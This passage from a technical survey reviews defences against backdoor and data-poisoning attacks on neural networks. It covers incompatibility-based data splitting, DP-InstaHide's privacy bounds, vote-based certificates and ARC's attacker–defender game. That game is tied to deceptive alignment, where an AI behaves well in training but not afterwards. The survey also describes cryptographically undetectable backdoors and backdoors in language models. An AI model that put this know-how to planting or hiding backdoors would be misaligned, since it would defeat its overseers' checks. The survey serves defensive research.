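Jin and colleagues prove in general that if every subset of the clean data is incompatible with every subset of the poisoned data, and vice versa, the smallest set with the lowest self-expansion error is entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Removing that set and repeating the procedure splits the whole training set into pure groups.

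The defender still has to find out which groups are clean. Jin and colleagues train one network on each group and have it vote on the others, with larger groups getting more weight. They prove that the vote correctly identifies the clean groups if two conditions hold. Clean data must make up more than half of the total, and a network trained on clean data must do better than guessing on other clean data but no better than guessing on poisoned data.

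Experiments are needed to show whether real attacks meet these conditions. Jin and colleagues construct one backdoor in a linear classifier and prove that it meets them. On CIFAR-10, they found adding poisoned samples lowered accuracy on clean training images in every attack they tried. This supports the assumption, but they tested random samples of the data, while the theorem requires incompatibility between all subsets.

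The exact procedure would also take far too long, because it averages over an enormous number of subsets. The practical algorithm trains on a random sample, keeps the images with the lowest loss and repeats this with a shrinking set. It reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 93% to 91%. The attack success rate counts only images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger. The method was less effective against larger attacks, succeeding in 50 of 55 scenarios when the attacker poisoned 5% of a class but in 36 of 55 at 20%.

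In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, this method beat the strongest-feature detector on six of the eight attacks. The two exceptions were clean-label attacks that added a patch without making the object harder to recognise. In the worse case, the retrained network correctly classified only 71% of images with the trigger, compared with 85% after using the strongest-feature detector. This is probably because the network can still learn what birds look like from a patched picture of a real bird, so training on either the clean or the poisoned data does improve accuracy on the other.

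### Limiting the influence of each training image

Another approach limits the effect a few poisoned samples can have, without trying to find them. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) applies mixup to *k* training images at a time, with equal weights, and adds random noise to every pixel. The network trains only on these noisy mixtures.

The guarantee comes from *differential privacy*, which requires that adding or removing one training image barely changes the probability of any result. A number ε sets the limit. Applying it once for each of *l* poisoned samples gives

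chance of a result with the poisoned samples ≤ e^(*l*ε) × chance without them.

Suppose that, without an attack, the trained network would have a 1% chance of labelling a particular patched truck "bird". The table shows the bound for ε = 0.1.

| Poisoned samples | Factor e^(*l*ε) | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 75 | 1,808 | no useful limit |

The factor grows exponentially with the number of poisoned samples, and the bound exceeds 100% by 47 samples. Borgnia and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of the attacker's cost, which measures how far the network is from what the attacker wants. With ε = 0.1, one poisoned sample can't reduce this cost below 90% of its original value, and ten can't reduce it below 37%.

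More noise allows a smaller ε. For *T* mixtures of *k* images each, with noise of scale σ, Borgnia and colleagues prove that ε is at most *T*/(*k*σ), and they also give a tighter formula. The strongest setting they highlight has σ = 16/255, about 6% of the range of a pixel. With 50,000 mixtures of four images each, drawn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the tighter formula gives ε ≈ 211. At that value, the bound allows a single poisoned sample to multiply a probability by about 10⁹¹, so it gives no useful guarantee.

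To reach ε = 0.1, the noise would need a scale of about 10, or ten times the full range of a pixel, which would make any picture unrecognisable. CIFAR-10 would need even more noise, because the theorem assumes that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1, and two CIFAR-10 images can differ by as much as 3,072.

The measured protection is much better than the bound. In 20 runs with the whole target class patched, CutMix reduced the ASR from 98.3% to 14.1%, a larger drop than in the four-run test described earlier, while mixup again had no effect. With a tenth of the class patched, CutMix reduced the ASR from 45.6% to 7.0% and mixup reduced it to 23.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly with both. But these backdoor tests used no noise, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

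Borgnia and colleagues tested noise against the adaptive version of Witches' Brew, the targeted attack without a trigger. MaxUp with noise of 16/255 stopped it completely. They describe the loss of accuracy from mixing and noise as small and plot it without listing the values, though MaxUp alone had lowered accuracy by six points in their earlier tests. They suggest that the defence does better than its guarantee because differential privacy covers the worst case, which rarely occurs in practice.

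One way to get a guarantee that applies to real images is to split the training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each and take a vote. Each poisoned sample is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 150 classifiers vote "truck" and 40 vote "bird", an attacker needs at least 55 poisoned samples to stop "truck" from winning, whatever the trigger. But each classifier has little data to learn from, which lowers the overall accuracy. A 2022 method of this kind, which Jin and colleagues cite as the state of the art at the time, could guarantee the right label for only 16% of CIFAR-10 images against 50 poisoned samples.

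Other certificates rely on added noise to hide the trigger. Pichler and colleagues point out that these work only for triggers that are very small in both area and strength.

### A game between attacker and defender

The defences so far assume that the attacker poisons the training data. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked what a defender can achieve against an attacker who may rewrite the model in any way. They define a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

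1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks a clean function *f* from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance selects one input *x*\* from that distribution to activate the backdoor.
3. The attacker picks another function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a small share *q* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and has to say which.

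The defender has a chance because *x*\* is chosen at random in step 2. An attacker who could choose *x*\* would take two functions that differ only on that input and call either one clean.

A defender with unlimited computing time wins almost every time if *q* is much smaller than 1/*d*, but otherwise has no such guarantee. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every combination of labels. For example, the class of rules "answer 1 if the image is brighter than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold can give a single image either label but can't give the darker of two images a 1 and the brighter one a 0. For neural networks, ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts *d* at roughly the number of parameters, so the guarantee for a network with ten million parameters would require *q*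 to be far below one in ten million.

The defender can win by learning the function again. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and repeats this with fresh inputs. The new functions then vote on the given input, and if the majority disagrees with the suspect function, the defender reports a backdoor. Suppose *q* is one in a million and *d* is 1,000. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one on which *f* and *f*\* differ, and the best learner errs on at most 0.5% of new inputs, so most of the votes should match *f*. Saha and colleagues follow similar reasoning when they remedy a backdoored encoder by training a new one to imitate it on clean images.

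That strategy can take exponential time. For defenders with realistic computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove three main results:

- If a class of functions is efficiently learnable from examples, it is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, though their counterexample is artificial.
- The class of all reasonably sized logic circuits is not efficiently defendable, under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.
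- Decision trees are defendable in the time it takes to evaluate one tree, if all inputs are equally likely.

The decision-tree defence counts how many tests an input goes through before reaching an answer. A rule that affects very few inputs must be deep in the tree. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of going through 20 or more tests, so an input that does is suspicious. The defender examines only how the function reached this one answer, without any learning or running other inputs. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences for richer classes of functions and leave open whether one exists for shallow circuits.

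These results don't transfer directly to the corner patch, because the game draws *x*\* from the ordinary distribution of inputs, where patched trucks hardly ever occur. A function relearned from ordinary photographs has no guarantee on patched ones. ARC sees a similar gap in its own application, AI systems that behave well in training but not afterwards, because their triggers wouldn't be selected at random.

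A follow-up, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), is more encouraging about poisoned data. It points out that a network that acquires a backdoor from labelled examples has learned the rule for recognising triggered inputs. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can recover the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, both attacker and defender could learn a backdoor that depended on one secret position in the input, but neither could learn one built on a hard cryptographic problem.

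But the defender needs those marked examples, which in the running example would mean having already identified dozens of patched trucks. The proof also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned images or write the backdoor directly into the weights.

### Invariance and latent separability

The existing guarantees offer little support for latent separability. The theorem for Spectral Signatures assumes that clean and poisoned examples are already far apart in the latent space, so it doesn't apply when an adaptive attack brings them together. The strongest-feature and incompatibility methods don't use the latent space, so they avoid that failure, but they depend on other assumptions.

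For invariance, the SCALE-UP theorem comes closest to a guarantee, but it describes a simplified model with half of the training set poisoned. Lyle and colleagues prove when training with augmentation makes a linear model invariant, but they don't deal with triggers. Users also can't always check a trained network for unwanted invariance. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a certain class of network can make very different inputs produce nearly the same output, in a way that no user can efficiently find even with all the weights.
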